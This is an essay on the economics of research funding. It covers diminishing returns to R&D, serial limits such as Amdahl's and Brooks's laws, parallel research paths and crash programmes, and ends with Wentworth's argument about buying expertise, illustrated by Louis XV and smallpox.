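Studies that try to work out what would have happened with less research funding mostly find that money helps. American officials still argue about this, and ITIF's *Comments to OMB Regarding Its Proposed Rule to Revise the Guidance* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, as saying that "more money has not meant more scientific discovery". This is a defensible description of the long-run trend, since research productivity has declined across the economy, but the trend doesn't show whether there would have been less discovery with less money.

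In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) compared research areas that received different amounts of NIH money because of quirks in the peer-review rules, rather than differences in their promise. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net gain of 2.3 patents by private companies. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette (2018), in *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, points out that Azoulay and colleagues found no measurable crowding out of private work. That seems to contradict Goolsbee, but both could be right. If NIH money raises pay throughout biomedicine, a comparison between areas within it will miss the effect.

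Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, avoid this difficulty by looking at the whole American economy. They examined every significant change since the Second World War in the R&D budgets of five federal agencies. Increases outside defence led to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher business productivity, with an implied return of 140 to 210 per cent. Because they compare money spent with productivity gained, any money that went into higher pay already counts against the return. However, a funder can raise general productivity without achieving a particular research goal.

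The gains in productivity took years to appear, and the supply of researchers also responds slowly to funding. AI systems aside, a funder in its first year can only compete for people who are already trained. Over five or ten years, more researchers can come from abroad. Romer reports that American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates a year in natural science and engineering until the mid-1980s and 19,000 in 1995. The number going to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, and the number going to foreigners rose from 4,500 to 9,000.

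Romer partly blames universities for the slow domestic response. His assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering what their graduates earned, and none gave figures, whereas seven of ten business schools put them in their application packs. Undergraduates also got lower marks in science courses. In a sample of selective universities, 54 per cent of students in second-level mathematics courses received an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English. He therefore recommends that governments spend directly on increasing supply, for example by paying universities to produce more science graduates and by funding more generous fellowships for doctoral students.

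The supply of researchers can grow a great deal over twenty years. The share of American workers employed as scientists and engineers in R&D rose from about 0.3 per cent in 1950 to 0.8 per cent in the late 1960s. But people drawn into a growing profession may be less suited to it than those who would have joined anyway. Sampat recalls in *Taking Stock* that Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research in the Second World War, told Congress in 1963 that if the country put enough money into research, "it will inevitably support the trivial and mediocre".

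In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) count researchers differently from Romer and find that researchers' share of the American workforce has tripled since the 1960s. They also estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because so many more people went to college. If so, the tripling raised effective research labour per worker by only about half.

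That estimate depends on inferring ability from earnings. For instance, people who leave research earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than average. Ekerdt and Wu also cite more direct evidence from Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2020). After a policy change in 2002, Danish universities admitted many more doctoral students, and the average IQ of those who enrolled dropped substantially.

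## Why each further advance tends to cost more

Even a funder with all the able researchers it wants, at a steady wage, may find that each advance takes more of their work than the one before. Economists describe this with an idea production function, an equation relating research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new advances. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced the version that is now standard:

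New ideas per year = c × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of knowledge and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they find ideas only 41 per cent faster, because some duplicate each other's work.

The exponent φ (phi) measures the net effect of existing knowledge on the search for more. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains that past discoveries make researchers more productive when φ is above zero and less productive when it is below zero. Both effects can operate in one field. A new microscope helps later researchers, but researchers also tend to solve the easier problems first, which leaves the harder ones for later.

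Romer's 1990 growth model set φ, which measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers make new discoveries, at 1. This implied that a country with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast forever. Industrial countries had hired many more researchers without growing faster, so Jones changed the model to set φ below 1. A fixed number of researchers then produces a smaller percentage improvement each year.

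### What an earlier date costs

Under the formula, the completion time for a given goal and starting point is proportional to L^(−λ), whatever the value of φ. The table shows the results for a goal that 1,000 researchers would reach in 30 years, when λ is 0.5.

| Researchers | Years to reach the goal | Total researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 |
| 4,000 | 15 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 95,000 |
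| 100,000 | 3 | 300,000 |
| 900,000 | 1 | 900,000 |

Increasing the number of researchers tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, shortens the project from 30 years to about 9.5, and halving the time takes four times as many researchers. Total work also rises, so finishing in one year takes 30 times as many researcher-years as finishing in 30. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, λ would be 1, and 10,000 of them would finish in three years with the total still at 30,000 researcher-years.

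In this calculation, the funder always reaches the goal, and with enough money can reach it by any date. This is optimistic, because the formula has no minimum time and assumes that the goal is possible.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues looked for rising costs in a range of industries, products and firms. For each, they divided a rate of improvement, such as the yearly percentage growth in crop yields, by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that pay rises would not count as extra research.

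The best-known example in the 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doublings continued for decades, but the latest ones the paper covers took more than 18 times as many researchers as those of the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares growth in crop yields with research on seeds between 1969 and 2009. Improvement per researcher fell by about 3 per cent a year for cotton and 10 per cent a year for corn, with soybeans and wheat in between. In medicine, the paper finds that the number of new American drugs per researcher fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015, and that each clinical trial on heart disease or breast cancer came to be associated with fewer years of life saved.

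For the American economy as a whole, the measure of improvement was growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and equipment do not explain. Growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, halving about every 13 years. To keep productivity growing at a steady rate, the country would need to double its research effort just as often.

Jones (2021) calculates from two of these results that, if λ is 1, φ is about 0.8 for chips and about −2 for the economy. At those values, keeping the time per doubling constant takes 15 per cent more researchers for each doubling of chip density and eight times as many for each doubling of the economy's productivity. The number of chip researchers had to rise eighteenfold only because density doubled about 21 times.

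The same data fit other pairs of values. If λ is 0.5, φ for the economy comes out at −0.5. The totals therefore cannot show how much of the rising cost comes from duplicated work and how much from the easier ideas already having been found. The difference matters to funders because spending more slowly can reduce duplication but cannot bring back the easy ideas.

Education may account for part of the cost. Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, describes the economist Benjamin Jones's theory of the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before reaching the frontier, so researchers specialise, start original work later and rely on larger teams.

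### An economic limit to science

People worried about the rising cost of science long before economists had these figures. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* to trace the growth of science back to the 1660s. He found that the numbers of researchers and papers had doubled roughly every 10 to 15 years. Price predicted that this growth would level off, because science cannot keep growing faster than the population that supports it. Sobkowicz points out that growth has not levelled off, and cites an estimate that scientific output has grown by about 5 per cent a year since 1945.

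More papers do not necessarily mean more major discoveries. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that each further fundamental advance requires exponentially more resources, even though much remains to be discovered. If each major step costs ten times as much as the last, a society that doubles its research spending every 15 years can afford a new step about every 50 years.

Research spending cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely. If it starts at 3 per cent of national income and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, research would take up all of national income after about 130 years. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, advances would come about 116 years apart. Science would slow down for economic reasons, even though much would remain to be discovered.

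Jones estimates that more than 80 per cent of American growth since 1950 came from better education, better use of people's talents and a rising share of people doing research. None of these trends can continue indefinitely.

The physicist Claudius Gros found patterns like Rescher's in two long records (*Pushing the complexity barrier*, 2012). The highest national life expectancy for women rose steadily by about 2.4 years per decade for 170 years, but in the last half-century spending on health care grew roughly exponentially. At the rates Gros measured for German weather forecasts, the error in one-day forecasts would halve every 10 years and the error in seven-day forecasts every 40 years, while computing power doubled every 18 months.

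Halving the error therefore took about 100 times as much computing for the one-day forecast and about 100 million times as much for the seven-day one. Better models and observations also contributed, so extra computing alone would have achieved less. Gros calls this a "complexity barrier" but says the barrier is "not hard", because progress continues as long as spending keeps growing.

Like the studies of grant size, Gros's results support funding many small projects rather than a few large ones. This works if the results of separate projects add up. For example, ten modest improvements to different drugs may be worth more than one large improvement. It does not work for particle colliders, because ten small ones cannot run the experiments that require a large one.

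### Is the decline a matter of measurement?

Bloom and colleagues treat a constant percentage improvement per researcher as the normal case. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark. For chips, research productivity falls when measured by percentage improvement but rises when measured by the number of transistors added. A doubling after 21 earlier doublings adds about two million times as many transistors to a chip as the first one did, so even with 18 times as many researchers, each adds over 100,000 times as many. For the economy, research productivity appears to fall on either measure, because a negative φ means that absolute improvements are getting harder too.

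Another objection is that productivity growth may be a poor measure of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched American patents to confidential census records on firms from 1977 to 2021. They found the same divergence as Bloom and colleagues, with research inputs tripling while the growth of sales per worker changed little. But patents per dollar of R&D rose, as did breakthrough patents per dollar. Firms whose patents grew faster also continued to raise their sales per worker faster.

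The growth that patents did not explain had weakened. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from each other's ideas, and Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. But patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and unpatented ideas could have become scarcer.

Even these results show strongly diminishing returns within a firm. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its R&D spending could expect about 20 per cent more patents. By the mid-2010s it could expect about 39 per cent more, still far short of double.

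Two recent studies of American manufacturing disagree more directly. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that the return on an extra dollar of R&D rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. They argue that firms are better at innovating but that rivals make each innovation obsolete sooner. In *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, Lashkari and Pearce (2026) found that R&D had a weaker effect on productivity over 1987–2022 than over 1987–2006. Growth in output per hour fell from about 3.5 per cent a year before 2007 to almost nothing after 2010, although R&D spending rose. The slowdown affected large and small firms, in fast-growing and slow-growing industries.

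Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of firms. Lashkari and Pearce's company data cover only publicly listed firms, and Fort and colleagues also found fewer patents per researcher among listed firms. But Lashkari and Pearce see the same weakening in data for whole industries, so the choice of firms cannot be the full explanation.

Measures based on citations have not settled the matter either. One well-known study found that the average paper from 2010 was about 90 per cent less "disruptive" than one from 1945, meaning it did less to redirect later work. Sobkowicz lists several critics who question the index behind that figure, along with a 2026 review that defends the finding of a decline. For a funder with a single goal, a field's own record, such as yields per researcher or drugs per dollar, is a better guide than any of these averages.

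### Can better tools bring the cost down?

Ideas can get harder to find while people get better at finding them. The essay *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that growth depends on the balance between the two, and that the improvements outweighed the added difficulty over most of history, as shown by faster growth. But it counts larger total inputs among the improvements, and a funder has to pay for those. A tool that lets the same budget achieve more, by contrast, would save money.

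Drug research has had many such tools. Jack Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* lists DNA sequencing, automated screening of compounds and computer-aided design among those that arrived or became far cheaper between 1950 and 2010. Yet over the same period, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of R&D, after inflation, fell about a hundredfold. Scannell and colleagues had described this trend in 2012 as a halving roughly every nine years, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. They named it Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. The fall is much larger than the fivefold one that Bloom and colleagues found, partly because it is measured from twenty years earlier and per dollar rather than per researcher.

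Scannell blames much of the problem on past successes, rather than on a shortage of compounds or ideas for treatments. When a drug's patent expires, generic copies often sell for about a tenth of the price, and they now make up over 90 per cent of American prescriptions. A new antidepressant has to compete with good, cheap old ones, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

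Those diseases also lack good laboratory models, the animals or cell cultures on which researchers test a compound before trying it in people. Models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted well which drugs would work, but once researchers had found those drugs, companies had little commercial reason to keep using the models. With a poor model, a company can test a hundred times as many compounds and still choose the wrong ones. Cheaper screening therefore did little to help researchers predict which compounds would work in people, the step that was holding drug research back.

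Better models might do more, but a company that pays for one cannot keep the benefit to itself, because once an early trial shows that a new way of attacking a disease works, competitors can use it for free. Scannell thinks companies therefore spend too little on models, which leaves an opening for governments and charities that don't need to make a profit.

The long fall in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010. Genetics had made it easier, mainly for rare diseases, to identify patients whose illness had the same cause and to build good models of that illness. American regulators approved 46 new drugs in 2025, compared with 20 in 2005, according to Charles River Laboratories, which does research for drug makers. But Scannell calls the improvement in drugs per dollar modest, and each new drug now suits fewer patients on average.

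The improvement may not last. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports 79 new medicines worldwide in 2025 and early signs that AI helps, but development times were as long as at any point in the past decade. According to *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026), the number of new drug candidates companies created fell by 32 per cent over five years while R&D spending rose by 45 per cent. That is less than half as many candidates per dollar, though companies may also have become more selective about what they take forward.

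In 2025, Deloitte put the average forecast return on 20 companies' late-stage drugs at 7.0 per cent, the third annual rise in a row. A few makers of obesity drugs raised that average, and the median company's return was only 4.0 per cent. Higher expected sales also do not reduce the cost of finding a new drug.

### New fields

Rising costs in old fields might matter less if researchers kept opening new ones. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 300,000 economics papers from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of papers rose to a peak and then fell. Newer topics replaced older ones, and the total numbers of papers and citations kept rising.

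The number of authors rose faster still, by 4.7 per cent a year compared with 3.2 per cent for papers. At those rates, 70 years produces about 25 times as many authors but nine times as many papers. Aghion and colleagues think this is at least partly because the journals they studied now publish a wider range of authors, who also write for other journals. Their study shows that economists have not run out of things to write about, but it cannot show what each new topic contributed to any particular goal.

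New fields are most useful to a funder who will accept any good idea. A funder who wants a drug for Alzheimer's disease gains nothing when researchers move to a more promising field, unless that field produces something Alzheimer's research needs, as genetics did for research on rare diseases.

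## Work that more money cannot hurry

Real projects contain serial work, meaning steps that must be done one after another, so they have a minimum duration however many researchers a funder hires. A chemist can't test a compound before somebody has made it, and often can't choose the next compound sensibly until the test is over. The idea production function omits this limit, so it implies that a funder who hires enough researchers can reach a goal by any date.

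The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) estimated how much such steps limit the speed gained by joining many processors together. About 40 per cent of the instructions computers carried out were housekeeping, such as managing data, and seemed to be sequential. A machine built for a single purpose might halve that share, but he thought it very unlikely that any machine could cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a computer to five to seven times the speed of a single processor, however many processors it had.

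His paper contained no equations, but engineers now write the argument as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be done in parallel, and n is the number of processors or research teams. Suppose a project would take one team ten years, and two of those years are serial work, so p is 0.8.

| Teams | Years to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
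| 2 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.008 | 4.98 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 |

Because a fifth of the project is serial, no budget can make it more than five times faster. Going from 10 teams to 100 saves less than nine months, and going from 100 to 1,000 saves under four weeks. Money does more if it can shorten the serial part. If a better instrument cut the two serial years to one, a hundred teams would finish in about 13 months. Amdahl similarly advised computer designers that work on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

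Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. In a 2007 note on a reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the serial share can become negligible in larger problems. A hundred teams with the full ten years could do a hundred times as much of the parallel work. That helps a funder who wants many results, but not one who wants a particular result sooner.

### Adding people to a late project

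Adding people to a project can also create more work. The best-known account is Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). In 1964 and 1965 Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at its peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. Brooks concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a law he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification.

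Newcomers need training, and experienced staff have to stop their own work to provide it. The manager must also divide the job again, which wastes some of the work already done. Larger teams also need more communication. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people have n(n − 1)/2 links between them, so 3 people have 3 links, 10 have 45 and 1,000 have 499,500.

Suppose a job takes 100 person-months of work, and each link uses up another half a person-month over the life of the project.

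| People | Links | Months to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 21 |
| 10 | 45 | 12.25 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.75 |
| 40 | 780 | 12.25 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 25.75 |

Twenty people finish soonest. Forty take as long as ten, at four times the cost, and a hundred are slower than five.

Brooks illustrates his law with an invented project, not records from OS/360. Three programmers have four months for a job, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months of work remain, so the three would finish at the end of the fifth month without help. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. Only two people do planned work that month, so seven person-months of work remain for the team of five.

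That would take them 1.4 months, so they would still finish earlier than the original three. Brooks says the product will be just as late as before, because dividing the work again and testing it for longer take up the difference. This is true only if the redivision and extra testing take three person-months, and the extra staff make the project later only if they take more. His example therefore shows how the law could hold, but whether it does depends on how much work these two tasks add.

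Software also has a large serial part. Brooks's rule of thumb was to spend a third of the schedule on planning, a sixth on writing code and half on testing. Much of the testing has to be sequential because programmers must fix one error before they can find the next. Even if extra programmers wrote all the code instantly, the project would finish only 1.2 times as fast.

A small team avoids most communication but may be far too slow. Brooks calculated that ten excellent programmers would still have needed ten years for OS/360, even if each were seven times as productive as a mediocre one and easier communication multiplied their output by another seven. He favoured a proposal by Harlan Mills for teams of about ten, in which a single "surgeon" designs and writes the program while the others support the surgeon. If 200 people work in twenty such teams and only the surgeons coordinate between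 teams, 190 pairs of people have to coordinate across teams, compared with 19,900 pairs if everyone had to coordinate with everyone else.

### Do larger teams get less done?

Later researchers have tested part of this on open-source software, whose public records show who changed which lines of code. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with more than 100,000 developers in total. Each developer produced much less in larger teams, and changes in how team members edited one another's code could explain the drop.

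*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues instead that the output of open-source teams grows faster than their size. (Maximilien Ringelmann reported in 1913 that people become less productive as their group grows.) Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of projects. Gote and colleagues drew their sample from a pool in which nearly 60 per cent of projects had only two to four developers. A simple random sample would have revealed little about large teams, so they took similar numbers of projects from each range of team sizes. They found that careless selection could produce a spurious positive relationship between team size and productivity.

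Both effects may be real at different team sizes. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than the team, though by less once a team had more than ten members. It also cites evidence that productivity is higher when a few developers do most of the work and others contribute occasionally, much as in Mills's surgical teams.

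The software that researchers use to extract the records adds some uncertainty. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) used four extraction tools to repeat three influential studies based on such records. The main conclusions of two studies held up, but the third study's conclusion depended on the tool.

The open-source evidence does not test what happens when a manager adds staff to a late project. Open-source contributors are often volunteers who come and go, and a project that is going well may attract more of them. A larger team can also finish sooner even if each member produces less. If doubling a team cuts each member's output by 20 per cent, the team still produces 60 per cent more. The evidence supports Brooks's view that coordination takes a lot of effort, but his stronger claim about late projects still rests mainly on his experience and reasoning.

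Teams of AI agents also have coordination overhead. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that teams with tasks assigned in advance speed up roughly as the classic scaling laws for computers predict. When the agents had to organise themselves, they lost time to communication and to waiting for the slowest member. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that restricting which agents interact with each other can limit this overhead.

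### Waiting for nature

Some steps take a long time even if nobody has to coordinate with anyone. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Much research involves this kind of waiting.

In a medical trial, money can shorten some of the waiting by paying for more participants, if enough people are willing to join. Suppose researchers need to record 200 heart attacks, and 1 per cent of participants have one each year. They need about 20,000 patient-years of observation, which they could get by following 2,000 people for ten years or 20,000 people for one. But the one-year trial can't show whether a drug stops working in the third year of treatment or causes harm in the eighth, however many people take part.

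Breeding animals has a similar limit. Researchers traditionally move a gene from one strain of mouse into another by crossing the offspring back to the second strain for about ten generations. At ten weeks a generation, that takes nearly two years, and buying more mice does not shorten a generation. Researchers have since learned to edit genes, which lets them avoid the wait for many such changes by making them directly in the strain they want, within months.

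Engineers who need to know how a material ages often heat it. Many chemical reactions go roughly twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature, so at 40 °C above normal a plastic may age 16 times as fast, and 15 months in an oven can stand in for 20 years of use. This works only if the heat speeds up the same reactions that damage the plastic in normal use. If it also melts part of the material or drives out moisture, the sample may fail in a way it never would in use, or survive when it would normally have cracked.

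Doctors use substitute measures too. HIV takes years to cause AIDS, but a blood test shows within weeks whether a drug is reducing the amount of virus. The test is a good guide because the virus causes the disease, and patients stay well when drugs keep the virus at a low level.

A measure that only predicts an illness can mislead doctors, because a drug can improve the measure while harming patients in another way. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave some of them drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

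Researchers usually have to run at least one trial long enough to compare a substitute with the outcome that matters before they know whether it is reliable. They can then use it to test later drugs of the same kind, but a drug that works differently may need another long trial. Substitutes therefore save the most time in fields where researchers have already completed some long trials.

### What it costs to finish sooner

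The economists Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer studied American weapons development in the early 1960s. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) recalls the three ways they found to save time. A manager can assign more people, start a step before the previous one has yielded all its information, or pursue parallel paths, funding several approaches to one goal because nobody knows which will work.

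General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told them that there was no trade-off between time and cost because the quickest approach was also the cheapest. They agreed with him up to a point. A slow project pays its overheads for longer, so removing idle time saves money as well. Once the idle time is gone, each further month saved costs more.

This cost is hard to estimate from real projects because hardly anyone develops the same product twice at different speeds. *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) compared the actual durations of 29 product innovation projects with the durations that would have maximised expected profits. That comparison depended on managers' own estimates of figures nobody could observe.

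Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, used a mathematical model instead. If each attempt fails with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − q^N

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. If each attempt takes a year, a funder can pay for all 22 at once and have the answer in a year, or run them one at a time and stop at the first success. The slower plan has the same chance of succeeding and needs only about nine attempts on average, but it takes about nine years on average and could take 22.

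Each further saving of time costs more than the last. In one of Scherer's examples, each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of success, so 60 attempts give a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. By his formula, spreading them evenly over 25 periods costs about $20,000 on average, because an early success usually makes the later attempts unnecessary. Using five periods costs about $25,000 on average, using two costs about $36,000, and running all 60 attempts in one period costs $60,000.

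Parallel paths can occasionally save both time and money. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Richard Nelson recommended them to the Air Force for the early, cheaper stages of ambitious programmes. Scherer works through an example that Nelson published in 1961, in which each prototype of a new fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40 per cent chance of proving good. If it does, finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes $100 million and 50 months.

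| Prototypes | Average cost | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 |
| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and quicker than building one, because the second reduces the risk of having to finish a bad design. Scherer added the last row, which Nelson had left out, for a plan in which the Air Force builds a new prototype only when the previous one disappoints. This plan costs less than any of the parallel plans but takes longer. Building three prototypes at once costs about $10 million more than this plan and saves about 19 months. But no number of prototypes can bring the average below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and then 20 months of development.

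Companies often try many approaches while each one is cheap, then narrow them down. In 1934 DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon, and took five of them further. Scherer's later calculations support spreading the attempts out a little over time. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a success is worth 25 times the cost of an attempt every year, a company that runs all its attempts at once does best with 108, which give it a 66 per cent chance of succeeding. If it can use two rounds, it does best to plan for up to 174 attempts, which raise the chance to 83 per cent but take 1.42 years on average instead of one. Further rounds add much less to its profit.

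### When every attempt rests on the same premise

These calculations assume that attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that all 22 teams are trying to block the same protein because they believe it causes a disease, and there is an even chance that they are wrong. If they are right, each team has a 20 per cent chance of success. Each team still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 90 per cent to 49.6 per cent. A thousand more teams could not raise it above 50 per cent, because they will all fail if the protein does not cause the disease.

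A funder gains more by looking for a different premise than by adding teams. If 11 of the 22 teams work on an unrelated theory with the same odds, the chance of at least one success rises to about 70 per cent. It also helps to run some attempts before the others. If the first ten fail, the chance that the protein is the cause falls from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent, and the funder can spend the remaining money elsewhere. If all the attempts start at the same time, the funder learns this too late to redirect the money.

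Teams that think differently can be hard to find. Scherer warned in 1966 that parallel projects within one organisation tend to follow the narrow range of approaches its leaders favour. His example was the Air Force's early emphasis on "heat sinks", masses of material that absorb heat, to protect missile warheads as they re-entered the atmosphere. Other engineers were testing coatings that burned away instead.

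Teams of AI agents can have the same weakness. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a way to estimate, from a small pilot, how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In some cases that number reaches a firm limit, and further agents add almost nothing. The same method can test whether mixing different kinds of model raises the limit. Funders have no such simple test for human research teams, but they can at least ask which assumptions the teams share.

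### What a crash programme buys

A crash programme spends far more than usual to reach a goal sooner. Some of the money pays for trying several approaches at once in case one proves to be wrong, as the Manhattan Project did to produce material for the bomb. Most of the approaches may turn out to be unnecessary, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the money spent on them isn't necessarily wasted.

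Money also lets people overlap steps they would normally do in sequence. Suppose a company needs two years to test a new battery material and three years to build a $500 million factory for it. It can start production after five years if it waits for the test results before building, or after three if it does both at once. If the material fails, the company will already have spent about $333 million on a useless factory. At a 40 per cent chance of failure, the average loss is about $133 million, which is the price of having the battery two years earlier. Governments paid for similar overlap when they ordered Covid-19 vaccines before the trials had finished.

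Two steps can overlap only when people can start the later one by guessing the result of the earlier one. A builder can lay a factory's foundations before a test is over, and if three materials look promising, a rich enough company can start three factories. But doctors can't observe a patient's tenth year on a drug before the ninth. A funder who wants ten-year results in ten years has to start testing every candidate drug now.

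## Paying for knowledge one cannot judge

Testing many candidates at once helps only if the funder can recognise the one that works. In *What Money Cannot Buy*, an essay from February 2020, Wentworth argues that rich buyers often can't. He starts with fields where outsiders struggle to judge performance, such as computer security. Many people in these fields claim to be experts, and some sincerely believe it. A buyer who isn't an expert can't tell which of them are competent, so offering more money doesn't get better work.

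Taking lessons may not help, because people who sell snake oil will also sell courses in making it. One of Wentworth's readers added that a buyer who hires an adviser to choose the expert must first choose the adviser. Wentworth suggests reading several viewpoints and favouring people who have something of their own at stake, but he calls such rules "leaky filters". He thinks the real solution is for buyers to learn the skill themselves and run their own trials.

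### Louis XV and the farmer

Wentworth's main example comes from 1774, when smallpox broke out in Dorset. Dairy workers who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, did not seem to get smallpox, so a farmer named Benjamin Jesty scratched pus from an infected cow into the arms of his wife and two sons. Smallpox killed Louis XV of France on 10 May that year. Wentworth argues that even a large royal reward would not have saved the king, because he could not have told Jesty from the many quacks and faith healers.

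The story about Jesty is largely accurate, and the Historical Association's *Benjamin Jesty* dates his experiment to the spring of 1774. The experiment went less smoothly than Wentworth suggests. His wife's arm became alarmingly inflamed, and people pelted Jesty when he went to market. But his sons later came into contact with smallpox without catching it.

Louis is a weaker example because he didn't need Jesty. Doctors could already protect people through inoculation, by putting a little material from a smallpox blister into a cut in the skin. The resulting infection could spread and sometimes kill, but it was far safer than catching smallpox in the ordinary way, which killed roughly 30 per cent of victims. The Suttons, a family of English inoculators, reportedly treated 55,000 people between 1760 and 1767 and lost six.

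Other monarchs without medical training managed to buy protection from smallpox. In 1768 Maria Theresa of Austria had her ambassador in London make enquiries, get a testimonial from leading British physicians and recruit a doctor, Jan Ingenhousz. He inoculated groups of charity children first, and members of the imperial family only after she was satisfied with the results. The same year, Catherine the Great of Russia hired another doctor, Thomas Dimsdale, for £10,000 and a pension of £500 a year.

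Louis had rejected the same protection. In 1756, when his cousin, the Duke of Orléans, asked permission to inoculate his family, the sceptical king replied, "You are master of your own children", according to Google Arts & Culture's *Sciences at Versailles part 6*. *The Politics of the Bagatelle* (Doe, 2022) describes long opposition from the French crown, and History News Network reports that Paris banned inoculation for five years after an epidemic in 1762. Louis may also have thought he was immune, because he had reputedly had smallpox as a child.

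Louis XV could have paid to be inoculated against smallpox, but he didn't. When he fell ill, his doctors were desperate enough to send for one of the Suttons, who ran an inoculation house outside Paris, but by then it was too late. The new king, Louis XVI, had himself and his two brothers inoculated the following month. Weiss and Esparza (2015), in *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, conclude that France could have avoided the old king's death if it had followed the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli's 1760 advice and inoculated widely.

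### Could a trial have found Jesty?

One of Wentworth's readers remarked that Louis was unlucky not to know about randomised trials. Wentworth replied that the king had only one chance and no data from earlier tests. There were no such data on cowpox, but England had tested inoculation in 1721. According to Weiss and Esparza, doctors inoculated condemned prisoners at Newgate, who had agreed in return for their freedom if they survived. One of them then had to spend time with a smallpox patient to see whether the protection worked. A second trial, on orphans, followed before Princess Caroline, the wife of the future George II, had her children inoculated.

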